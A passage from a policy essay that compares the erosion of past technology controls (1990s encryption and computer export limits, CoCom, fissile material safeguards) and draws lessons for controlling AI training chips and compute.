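The doubling rule from 1996 fits these records well. A machine costing under $250,000 broke a 56-bit key in 1998, and the 28 years since then should add almost 19 bits, for a key of about 75 bits. Cook's *New RSA number factored* equates the 862-bit number with a 74-bit key, and the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) equates the 896-bit one with about 76 bits. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, 30 GPU-years cost roughly $530,000, about twice the 1998 budget without adjusting for inflation. Comparing factoring with key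 search is only approximate, but the forecast is still within a bit or two after three decades.

The formula in *Is RSA broken?* implies that factoring a 1024-bit key would take about 30 times the work of factoring RSA-896. That is some 900 GPU-years, or a little over five months on 2,048 GPUs running full time. Old devices still use keys of this size. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers have already found a way to factor such keys with less work and reduced the work needed to forge signatures made with them.

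Breaking a 2048-bit key, the usual size today, would take about 35 billion times as much work as breaking RSA-896, according to the same formula. That is 35 doublings, or more than 50 years at one every 18 months, unless someone finds a better method or builds a large quantum computer. The US standards agency's final transition plan, published in October 2026, deprecates RSA after 2030 and disallows it after 2035 in the systems the agency governs, mainly because of quantum computers. The 40-bit limit had no such timetable, although the people who set it could have calculated one.

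### Failure or delay

*H200*, Lewis's essay on American export controls, counts encryption among their failures. Lewis writes that American software makers were losing their early lead to foreign companies until the government lifted the restrictions, and that they then outcompeted those companies and came to dominate internet software. That recovery suggests the restrictions did real but mostly temporary damage to the industry as a whole, whatever happened to individual companies.

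Defenders of the controls can reply that the aim was to limit the spread of strong encryption, not to stop every determined user. An agency that collects foreign communications in bulk benefits when ordinary people use weak ciphers, and most of them use whatever comes with their software. For most of the 1990s, the American browsers and office programs sold abroad came with 40-bit encryption. On this view, the controls worked as intended and delayed strong encryption for about a decade. Vermeer partly agrees and judges that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But the users who probably worried the security agencies most could still get it.

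The claim of a whole decade probably overstates the controls' effect. In early 2017, seventeen years after the relaxation, only about half of the pages people opened in Firefox used an encrypted connection. Websites had other reasons to delay, such as the cost and trouble of setting up encryption, and some of these would have slowed them in the 1990s too. Only the intelligence agencies know how much they learned from messages that stronger ciphers would have protected.

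Any delay also became less valuable to the NSA over time. In 1992 a foreign customer with 40-bit encryption was exposed mainly to governments and others with a lot of computing power. By 1997 that customer was exposed to anyone who could borrow a university's computers for an afternoon, including criminals and foreign intelligence services that wanted to read the traffic of American companies' customers and partners abroad.

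## Computer export limits of the 1990s

While the United States was limiting exports of encryption, it also limited exports of fast computers, as it had throughout the Cold War. By the 1990s its rules set the limit in computing power, which makes them the closest precedent for today's controls on AI chips. Although computers are physical objects, these limits did not last much longer than the ones on ciphers. The government raised the main limit 27-fold between 1996 and 2002, largely because ordinary computers kept reaching it.

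### CoCom and the agreement with Japan

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Most NATO members and Japan took part. Their officials met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, and they could block one another's sales. Until the mid-1980s, the restrictions covered nearly every computer a company might sell to a communist country.

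Governments first had to loosen export limits on personal computers. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) explain in *Building on the Basics* that so many companies were making and selling these machines around the world that no government could keep track. In January 1985 the US Commerce Department lifted its limits on the first group of them, including the IBM PC-XT.

Supercomputers looked much easier to control, because only American and Japanese companies made the leading models. In 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate sales to other countries, including non-communist countries that CoCom did not cover. For seven years they kept a list of the ten or so fastest models. Buyers in some countries had to accept safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance or software that recorded what the machine did.

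In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure CoCom had adopted the year before. MTOPS estimates how many calculations a computer's processors could perform if they never had to wait for anything, adjusted for the length of the numbers they handle. An exporter could calculate it for any kind of computer from the hardware specification. But it largely ignored how fast the processors could exchange data, which often determines how useful a machine is.

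CoCom closed in 1994, after its members stopped agreeing on whom to restrict. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much looser. Members share a control list and report some of their sales, but they cannot veto each other's exports, and a member may make a sale that another has refused.

### Tiers and thresholds

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by how likely they were to misuse a computer or pass it on.

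| Tier | Main countries | Licence rule in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia | No licence needed |
| 2 | South America, South-East Asia, South Africa, parts of Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Licence needed, and officials would normally refuse |

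Most of the argument was over Tier 3. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), traces how the Tier 3 limit changed. The separate limit for military buyers ended in 2000.

| Announced | Licence needed above | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Exports in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports in general |
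| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

The export limit rose from 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 to 190,000 in January 2002, a 27-fold increase, or one doubling about every 15 months. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 rule.

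The limit rose unevenly. It stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in the next two and a half. If chips doubled in speed every 18 months, as the industry expected, they became about five times faster while the limit stayed the same. The rule had covered only exceptional machines, but it was starting to cover office equipment. Congress had added to the delay in 1997 by making the president wait six months between justifying a higher threshold for advance notice of Tier 3 sales and putting it into effect.

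The last increase may have gone too far. Officials chose it because they expected servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, each rated at about 6,500 MTOPS, to become common. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the decision in August 2002. According to IT World Canada, the GAO called the decision "analytically weak", found that only one of ten companies it surveyed had such a server, and noted that Hewlett-Packard's largest Itanium server had 16 processors. A limit based on 16 processors would have been roughly 100,000 MTOPS, close to the 112,000 that doubling the 1996 limit every 18 months would have produced.

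### How ordinary parts became supercomputers

Commoditisation happens when a specialised product becomes a standard one that many sellers offer. A supercomputer of the early 1980s cost tens of millions of dollars, often needed liquid cooling, and depended on its maker's engineers. By the mid-1990s, a single-processor workstation could match or beat a single-processor Cray supercomputer from the late 1980s.

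Developing and manufacturing a new processor cost billions of dollars, and only the personal computer and workstation markets were large enough to repay that, so supercomputer makers started buying the same chips. Cray's T3D, for example, used a processor that Digital Equipment Corporation had designed for workstations. Goodman, Levin and colleagues noted in *High-Performance Computing* (1994) that manufacturers made such processors in runs of 100,000 or more, and that hundreds would fit in a suitcase.

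India obtained a Cray supercomputer for its weather bureau in 1986, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by the conditions and the price, Indian engineers built their own machine, the Param, from commercially available British and American processors. They introduced it in 1992 and installed more than 30, some in Canada, Germany and Britain.

A buyer could also start with a machine below the limit and upgrade it. Cray's CS6400 held up to 64 processors, and its owner could add processors while it was running. At a September 1998 hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, published as *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), the Commerce Department's export chief, William Reinsch, described machines that were under 2,000 MTOPS and so needed no licence, but that their owners could upgrade to 5,000 or 6,000.

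Clustering went further by connecting separate computers through a network and dividing a job among them. Four machines rated at 2,000 MTOPS add up to 8,000 on paper, more than the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3. How much of that power the owner can use depends on the job. If one computer needs time *T*, then *N* computers need roughly

T / N + C

where *C* is the time they spend exchanging data. Suppose a job takes one computer 100 hours. Sixteen computers could finish it in just over 6 hours if they hardly had to communicate. With 20 hours of communication they would need about 26, which is less than four times as fast as a single machine.

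In 1995 the networks between workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart found that clusters of up to about 16 workstations still did well on many tasks, such as analysing a large set of separate images. Clusters did badly on weather prediction, in which each part of the calculation repeatedly needs results from neighbouring parts. The study therefore did not use clusters to decide which machines were beyond export control. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *High Performance Computers* (2005) later described clustering with off-the-shelf parts as widespread and counted it as a factor in setting the limit.

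### The bounds of controllability

The Departments of Commerce and Defense had commissioned *Building on the Basics* to find out where a limit could sensibly be set. Goodman and colleagues started from three conditions for export controls. Important military problems must require a fast computer, a country of concern must be able to pursue those problems, and the machines must have features that let governments control them. A control has no purpose if either of the first two conditions fails, and it cannot work if the third fails.

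From these conditions they derived two bounds. The lower bound, *L*, is the performance of the best machine that governments cannot control, or of the best one that restricted countries already have, whichever is higher. The upper bound, *U*, is the performance needed for the least demanding important use above *L*. A limit makes sense only if

L ≤ limit < U

A limit below *L* burdens sellers without keeping much from anyone, and one above *U* allows the export of machines that the government wanted to withhold. If no important use needs more than *L*, no limit is sensible.

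Controllability is a matter of degree, and the study judged it by practical features. Small, cheap machines that dealers sell and owners can upgrade are harder to track than large ones that the maker installs. Companies' estimates of how many units they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a popular model became uncontrollable about two years after its first delivery, as a second-hand market developed.

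On this basis they put *L* at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. One group of military uses, mostly in research and design, required about 7,000 MTOPS or more. Another required about 10,000 or more and included detailed weather forecasting for military operations and defence against anti-ship missiles. But they expected *L* to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. Within five years, then, computers that could not be controlled would be powerful enough for uses in both groups.

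This forecast makes the long freeze at 7,000 MTOPS hard to defend. The number was reasonable when officials chose it, but their study predicted that it would be obsolete within a year or two and recommended a review at least once a year. Better software tends to lower *U* by reducing the computing power that a given problem needs, so only new and more demanding uses can keep the range from closing.

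In 1998 Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Many military uses needed fast computers, but it had become hard to find any that strongly met all three conditions.

### GAO's criticism

GAO thought the government had relaxed the limit without good evidence. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1995 study lacked evidence for its claim that these machines were uncontrollable. It also found that the study had not assessed how countries of concern could use the machines for military purposes, although the government had asked for that assessment.

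According to GAO, the study's principal author replied that the government's data were not good enough for such an assessment, and pointed out that the study had recommended collecting better data. GAO's witness at the Senate hearing accepted that only the government could have supplied the missing information. The second criticism therefore applies less to the researchers than to the officials who acted on their work.

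On the first charge, GAO and the Commerce Department were partly talking about different things. GAO looked for foreign availability and found little, because American companies dominated the market and restricted countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from anyone else without conditions. Reinsch answered that this no longer mattered much, because thousands of American machines were already in circulation abroad, some of them for sale second-hand on the internet. Both could be right, since the United States could be almost the only source of a product and still be unable to control where it went. But McLoughlin and Fergusson note that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable", so outsiders had no firm way to test officials' claims.

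They also disagreed about how much fast computers mattered. Reinsch argued that the weapons then in the American arsenal had been developed with machines below 1,000 MTOPS, and that test data and engineering experience were more important. Designers of the F-22 fighter had used a 958-MTOPS Cray. But an Energy Department study completed in June 1998 found that faster computers could help the nuclear programmes of China, India and Pakistan, and that India and Pakistan might benefit from machines of only 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. This added to the concern about exports but also weakened the case for the control, because by the Stanford estimate those machines were already below the level that anyone could control.

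### Enforcement

The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a sale needed a licence. Licence applications fell from 459 in 1995 to 125 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, companies sent 77 computers covered by the rules to China and 19 to India without an individual licence, on the understanding that the buyers were civilian.

That understanding was sometimes wrong. The United States had refused to approve computer exports for Russian nuclear work, but Arzamas-16, the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb, reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines anyway. American officials demanded the machines back, but after two years of negotiation Russia agreed instead to move them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town. The centre opened in October 1999.

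An American review reportedly found a Sun Microsystems computer at a military research institute in Changsha, China. One of Sun's Hong Kong distributors had allegedly sold it without a licence in 1997, and it went back to the United States that November. Sale through dealers was one of the features that Goodman and colleagues had associated with poor controllability.

Congress responded by requiring exporters to give notice of sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries, and officials to inspect the machines after delivery. China allowed no inspections until 1998. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 were still outstanding. Some were for computers no longer fast enough to need control, but the official also said that Chinese authorities had refused access to advanced machines with possible military uses. The inspections that did take place usually established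 where a computer was, but not what its owner was doing with it.

By 2004 the control affected very few sales. In that fiscal year the Commerce Department approved eight licences for computers, worth $39.3 million, while the United States exported about $40 billion worth of computers. The control once again covered the kind of machine it had started with. Officials expected no particular difficulty in enforcing a limit on the most advanced models, which a few companies made in small numbers. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed to replace MTOPS with a new measure, based on how many trillions of calculations a computer can do per second on long numbers.

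### How much CoCom achieved

The older Cold War controls have a better reputation. Goodman and colleagues call the control of fast computers then "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and found few cases in which a restricted country had secretly obtained and used one. Soviet computing was certainly behind American computing. The Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, the most powerful Soviet computer to enter series production, needed ten processors to reach 94 million calculations a second, while the American Cray-1 of the 1970s peaked at 160 million.

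Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, doubt that CoCom was the main reason the Soviet Union fell behind. They describe a porous system that Soviet agents evaded with front companies, bribes and theft. Using a defector's documents, the Pentagon estimated that Soviet acquisitions helped cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Lind and Mastanduno mainly blame the Soviet planned economy, which was bad at using the technology it obtained, because adopting anything new put factory managers at risk of missing their quotas.

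Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom "for all intents and purposes" worked, but its evidence also points to Soviet waste of imports, which would make the embargo look more effective than it was. Soviet archives show a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Olympic committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

Lind and Mastanduno cite the economist Philip Hanson's conclusion that CoCom "probably" delayed Soviet military development, and a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that controls on electronics contributed to a lead of two to five years. But they are more concerned with the problems the controls caused. The lists of controlled goods tended to grow, and in the 1980s the Pentagon was still trying to restrict personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The United States also tried to enforce its rules on companies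 in allied countries, which caused serious quarrels within NATO.

Each member's enforcement also depended on that of the others. Japan's Toshiba Machine at first refused to sell restricted milling machines to the Soviet Union, but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar ones. It and a Norwegian company supplied equipment that helped make Soviet submarines quieter.

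Some of the disagreement about CoCom comes from grouping different goods together. Smugglers could move chips and factory equipment, but a supercomputer was large, rare and hard to run without its maker's help. Reinsch told the Senate that the controls had helped keep such machines out of Soviet hands but had failed to stop smaller computers that sold in the thousands. On that account, the same control could work well in 1980 and badly in 1998 because the machines had changed, even though officials tried just as hard.

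### How AI training differs

In the 1990s a buyer could exceed the export limit with one machine or a few dozen processors, whereas a leading AI model needs thousands of chips at once. Computer makers of the 1990s expected to lose track of their machines once sales reached a certain volume, and individual AI chips already sell in numbers well above that. Smuggling some of these chips is therefore feasible, but hiding a data centre full of them is much harder.

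Training also needs much faster links than most of the old clusters had, because the chips repeatedly exchange intermediate results and often have to wait for one another. In the formula for clusters, adding chips reduces T / N but not *C*, so communication takes up a growing share of the time. A network that was good enough for sixteen workstations analysing separate images would leave thousands of AI chips idle.

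Parallel computers of the 1990s had a similar weak point. Intel built its iPSC/860 from standard processors, memory and disks. Goodman, Levin and colleagues thought the hardest parts for an outsider to obtain would be the proprietary chips that carried messages between processors. Even with those chips, the machine would have been almost useless without Intel's system software, which had taken hundreds of person-years to develop. This suggests that today's controls may depend on the connections between chips and on software as much as on the speed of each chip.

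Lind and Mastanduno describe how the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have invested in linking large numbers of weaker chips and in software that reduces the resulting losses. One expert they quote estimated that a job for 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could take 3,000 or more of the H800, a version with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At that rate, a developer would need at least three times as many chips and would spend more on electricity. This is a serious cost for a small developer, but a large company or a government may be willing to pay it.

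## Which features predicted erosion

People write about face search, satellite pictures, pathogen samples, police DNA databases, encryption and fast computers because the controls on them weakened, so these cases are poor evidence about controls in general. Someone who studied only bankrupt companies would find that nearly all of them had bank accounts, but this wouldn't explain the bankruptcies, because solvent companies have bank accounts too. To tell whether a feature predicts erosion, one also has to look for it in controls that lasted.

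Advocates of AI controls can make the opposite mistake. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide system for halting dangerous training runs, and cites the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement as encouraging precedents. The two treaties are among the best-regarded controls, but Wassenaar fits poorly with them because its members were controlling fast computers in the years when those limits eroded.

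The usual example of a control that lasted is the one on fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs.

### Fissile material

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons use about 90%. Uranium-235 behaves almost exactly like the rest of the uranium in chemical reactions and is only about 1% lighter, so an enrichment plant has to repeat a tiny separation many times. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. In the American bomb programme of the Second World War, roughly four-fifths of the money went to the two sites that produced these materials.

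The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checks that countries don't divert civilian material to weapons. Its inspectors keep accounts much as a bank does:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer should be close to zero. The agency wants to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which it sets at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This works well for fuel rods, which an inspector can count, but less well in a large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. If the plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

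Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and saw a possibility of 15, 20 or 25 in the 1970s. There are nine today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). South Africa also built weapons, then dismantled them. According to an analysis from the think tank Brookings, written after Russia invaded Ukraine, the same nine countries were nuclear powers thirty years earlier, although North Korea did not test a weapon until 2006.

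The gap between nine and Kennedy's 25 is weak evidence that the controls worked, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen without one. An earlier forecast of his was also too high. Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes him in a 1960 debate predicting 10, 15 or 20 nuclear nations by the end of 1964. There were five, even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet exist.

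R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, poses a more serious challenge. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) traces the history in twenty countries of the gas centrifuge, a machine developed in the 1960s that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Kemp concludes that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with modest resources. Countries' own abilities had grown, even though the technology had not advanced. Kemp says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

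If Kemp is right, controls on fissile material have also eroded, at least for capable states. Vermeer likewise writes that dozens of nations could build or acquire nuclear weapons, although only ten ever have. Countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not build weapons. Kemp attributes this to their economic and security ties to the United States and others, and to a widespread belief that responsible countries do without nuclear weapons.

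This argument works best for rich, well-run countries, which also had the least reason to upset their allies. Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not manage the research. Brookings lists both, along with Syria, among the countries that others coerced into stopping, by force or by diplomacy. Coercion depends on noticing a programme in time, which is easier when the programme needs large plants and years of work. So even after determined states could make the material, the difficulty of making it may have helped others catch them in time. That difficulty still stops everyone else, since no terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon.

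The controls have also failed outright. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq but missed a secret enrichment programme. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. Vermeer adds that Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology from 1953, probably sped up proliferation, though much of today's inspection system grew out of it.

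The current failure is in Iran, which declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the visit never took place because Israel started bombing that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the IAEA admits that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States and three European governments accused Iran in November of "stonewalling".

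### How long each control lasted

Each control's lifetime below starts in the year it took effect or the year there was first something for it to restrict. It ends in the first year when someone outside the control had a comparable capability or showed that it was within reach. Later changes to the law don't affect the end date.

| Control | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | 2011: Google says it has withheld its own | 2017: Clearview and PimEyes begin | 6 |
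| Sharp satellite pictures | 1992: Congress requires licences | 2012: Airbus matches the sharpest pictures American companies may sell | 20 |
| Smallpox samples | 1984: only two laboratories still hold the virus | 2018: scientists publish the synthesis of a related virus | 34 |
| Police DNA databases | 1998: the FBI opens its national database | 2018: genealogy sites lead police to the Golden State Killer | 20 |
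| Strong encryption | 1976: academics publish public-key encryption | 1991: PGP appears as a free program | 15 |
| Fast computers | 1984: the United States and Japan coordinate their sales | 1999: government advisers report powerful clusters built from ordinary parts | 15 |
| Fissile material | 1970: the Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | None yet, or the 1980s for capable states | 56 so far, or 10 to 20 |

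Several of these dates are arguable. If the encryption control is dated from the 40-bit limit of 1992 instead of from 1976, it had failed a year before it began, because PGP was already available. The smallpox date marks a weakening rather than a collapse, because nobody is known to have made the virus.

The next table compares the same cases on eight features that might explain the differences. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably go the other way.

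| Feature | Faces | Satellite pictures | Smallpox samples | Police DNA | Encryption | Computers | Fissile material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying costs almost nothing | Yes | Once taken | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outsiders can gather or make it | Cheaply | At high cost | With expert skill | Cheaply | Cheaply | Fairly cheaply | States, over years |
| Foreign suppliers sell it | Not needed | Yes | No | Not needed | Yes | Few | Few |
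| Civilians buy the same item | Yes | Some | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Limit is a fixed number | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better methods reduce the need | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Violations are visible | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Often | Rarely | Sometimes | Mostly |
| Main suppliers agree | No | No | Yes | No | No | Until 1994 | Mostly |
| Years to erosion | 6 | 20 | 34 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 56 so far, or 10 to 20 |

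### Physical goods and information

In a RAND report, Vermeer finds that information is much harder to govern than physical assets. Vermeer accepts that classification and similar tools are often necessary, but thinks they are rarely enough without some physical asset to watch.

In 1946 Congress put both fissile material and the technical knowledge of how to produce it under a new Atomic Energy Commission, hoping to keep the bomb an American monopoly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. Spies had given it the design, but it still had to build its own reactors and plants, and most countries that followed have faced a similar expense. A published file, by contrast, is free to the next user. The real advantage of a physical input seems to be that it still costs money to get after the first outsider has paid for it.

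It is harder to show that being physical matters most. Vermeer scores four technologies on features that include controllable physical assets and high barriers to entry. Nuclear technology has both and encryption has neither, so comparing them can't show which feature matters more. Genetic engineering is a better test because Vermeer scores it as having physical assets but low barriers. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genomes he had edited as embryos, in breach of Chinese regulations. The authorities punished him afterwards, but the physical nature of the work had not stopped him.

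Fast computers, which are not among Vermeer's four technologies, are an even harder test. In December 2000, the licensing limit for countries such as China and Russia was 28,000 MTOPS, but GAO pointed out that people had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Nobody had to copy or smuggle a supercomputer to exceed the limit. GAO also printed a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, one of the restricted countries.

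The 70,000 figure is a theoretical maximum, and officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to do much of the job scheduling and data transfer by hand. GAO still judged the whole system of control ineffective, and none of the three replacement measures then under study would have solved the clustering problem.

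The lifetimes give Vermeer only weak support. Excluding fissile material, controls on physical inputs (satellites, smallpox samples and computers) lasted 23 years on average, and controls on information lasted about 14. But both averages are just under 14 years if one counts the computer limit from 1996, when officials set it at 7,000 MTOPS, and ends the smallpox case in 2002, when the poliovirus work showed that a sequence could replace a sample. Both choices are defensible.

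Vermeer allows for this result, warning that control of hardware may fail if people can create dangerous AI models on general-purpose machines. A physical input cannot be copied, but it can still be substituted or resold, which is how the computer limits failed.

### The cost of getting the input another way

Outsiders could gather or make a substitute for every input in the table, but the cases differ in who could do it. One programmer could write a strong cipher, and a start-up could collect images of faces. A satellite required a large company or a government, and fissile material requires a state willing to spend years on it.

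This cost does not closely track how long the controls lasted. Police DNA limits lasted as long as satellite licensing, although uploading a DNA profile costs far less than launching a telescope. The DNA limits lasted because the cost fell late. In 1998 almost nobody outside a laboratory could have had their DNA read, so police had no rival database to search. Once consumer tests became cheap, the limits failed within a few years. A control's age is therefore a poor guide to how secure it is, because a control can last a long time while the alternative is expensive and fail quickly when the price drops.

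Better methods usually erode a bottleneck by making it easier to get around. DNA synthesis made a smallpox sample less necessary, and better neural networks learned more from each photograph. But a bottleneck can also erode without any new method. In Kemp's account of centrifuges, manufacturing tools that were exceptional in the 1950s became ordinary, so more countries could build the same machine.

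Saying that a control erodes when outsiders can easily get the input is nearly circular, so the claim is useful only if someone can measure that ease beforehand. Goodman and colleagues suggested a way to do this in 1994, when they compared the parts inside supercomputers. Customised parts were easier to control because makers produced them in small quantities and sold them through few channels, and buyers had no ready substitute. Off-the-shelf processors had none of these features. An official can check for all three before a control fails.

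### Foreign suppliers and civilian buyers

American export law has long treated foreign availability as the main sign that a control is no longer worth keeping. According to GAO's summary, the Export Administration Act of 1979 defined foreign availability as foreign sources offering comparable goods in sufficient quantity "so as to render the controls ineffective". A government can reasonably use that test to decide whether to lift a control, but the test cannot predict erosion, because applying it requires first finding that the control is ineffective.

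Foreign availability explains only some of the cases, even when it is defined loosely as a rival product on sale abroad. It was the main reason satellite licensing eroded and a large part of why the encryption rules did. But hardly any foreign companies sold fast computers to restricted countries, and the limits on those computers still eroded because American machines were already in circulation. Foreign availability doesn't explain the Clearview case either, since Clearview is an American company.

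Civilian demand predicted erosion better. People who wanted to share photographs, trace their ancestors or bank online paid for the things that the controls were meant to keep scarce. By the early 1990s, customers around the world bought about 500,000 workstations a year, according to Goodman and colleagues. Each contained the kind of processors that supercomputer makers had started to use. Demand on this scale pays for factories, creates a second-hand market and gives companies a reason to lobby against the controls. Of the six eroded inputs, smallpox samples, for which there is almost no civilian demand, remained a bottleneck longest.

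Controls are more likely to erode when civilians buy the same item that the control restricts. Civilian interest in the technology as a whole matters much less. Dozens of countries have wanted nuclear reactors, for example, but few have built weapons. One likely reason is that reactor fuel is not weapons material, so a country can buy the fuel without getting the dangerous item, although an enrichment plant of its own would bring it much closer. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) notes that many of today's newcomers to nuclear energy, such as Saudi Arabia and Turkey, are in unstable regions that might give them a motive to build weapons. Computers had no similar gap between civilian and restricted items, because the processor in an office workstation could also go into a supercomputer.

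### Limits that stay the same

A number in a regulation goes out of date if the technology it measures keeps improving. This happened to the thresholds for key length, satellite resolution and computer speed.

Repeatedly raising the computer limits spared exporters much paperwork but did not make fast computers scarce again. Even if officials had updated the limit every month, a laboratory in China could still have bought more computing power each year. The barriers around face search and police DNA eroded without any numerical limit. A fixed number therefore mostly determines how soon a failing control starts to look absurd. Encryption is a partial exception, because 40-bit products became so weak that the limit itself drove customers to foreign sellers.

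The IAEA's significant quantities have also stayed the same for decades. Critics have long called them too high, but nobody says that they go out of date every 18 months. A fixed limit is reasonable if it is based on something constant, and the behaviour of a chain reaction, unlike the speed of chips, does not change from year to year.

### Visible violations and agreement among suppliers

GAO records that Congress tightened the computer rules after unlicensed sales to Russian weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user came to light. Visibility helped in that case because someone had broken a rule and the government could act. It would not have helped against clusters, which broke no rule. It would not have helped with satellites either, because the French did not have to obey American licences, even though anyone could see their rockets launch.

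Governments have often been willing to act against nuclear weapons programmes they knew about, as they did with pressure or force against Iraq, Libya and Syria. Kemp's work suggests that such programmes are becoming harder to discover, since a hidden centrifuge plant is very hard to detect. Iran adds a further difficulty, because it is widely known that inspectors have lost sight of the Isfahan plant, yet more than a year of diplomacy and bombing has not got them in.

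Agreement among suppliers is hard to keep when it costs them sales. At the news conference where Kennedy gave his nuclear forecast, a reporter told him that America's main European allies had reportedly quadrupled their trade with the Soviet Union in eight years. He replied that there was "pressure always to dilute" CoCom's list of restricted goods, though NATO members had generally kept to it so far. CoCom survived another three decades, mostly because its members feared the same enemy.

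The two inputs with the best records, smallpox samples and fissile material, are also the two on which Washington and Moscow broadly agreed even during the Cold War. There was almost no civilian market for smallpox or weapons-grade uranium, so neither government was giving up much business. We can't tell from these cases whether the agreement or the lack of a market mattered more. Agreement is not enough by itself, though. The United States and Japan coordinated their computer limits, but the limits still failed once ordinary parts could do the same work.

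### Ranking the features

The cost of getting the input, or a substitute for it, explains erosion best. Copyable files, foreign suppliers and better methods all lower that cost, so treating them as separate causes would count the same thing several times. Civilian purchases of the same item rank second, because they tend to lower the cost and put stock into circulation. Visibility and agreement among suppliers can't keep an input scarce, but they may explain why so few of the countries able to make fissile material have turned it into weapons. Fixed limits rank last.

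Seven cases can't establish a ranking like this one. Eight yes-or-no features can combine in 256 ways, so the cases cover less than 3% of the possibilities. Chance alone could also produce a convincing pattern. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each case had a given feature. The probability that the feature would match the outcome perfectly in all seven cases, in one direction or the other, is

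2 × (1/2)⁷ = 1/64

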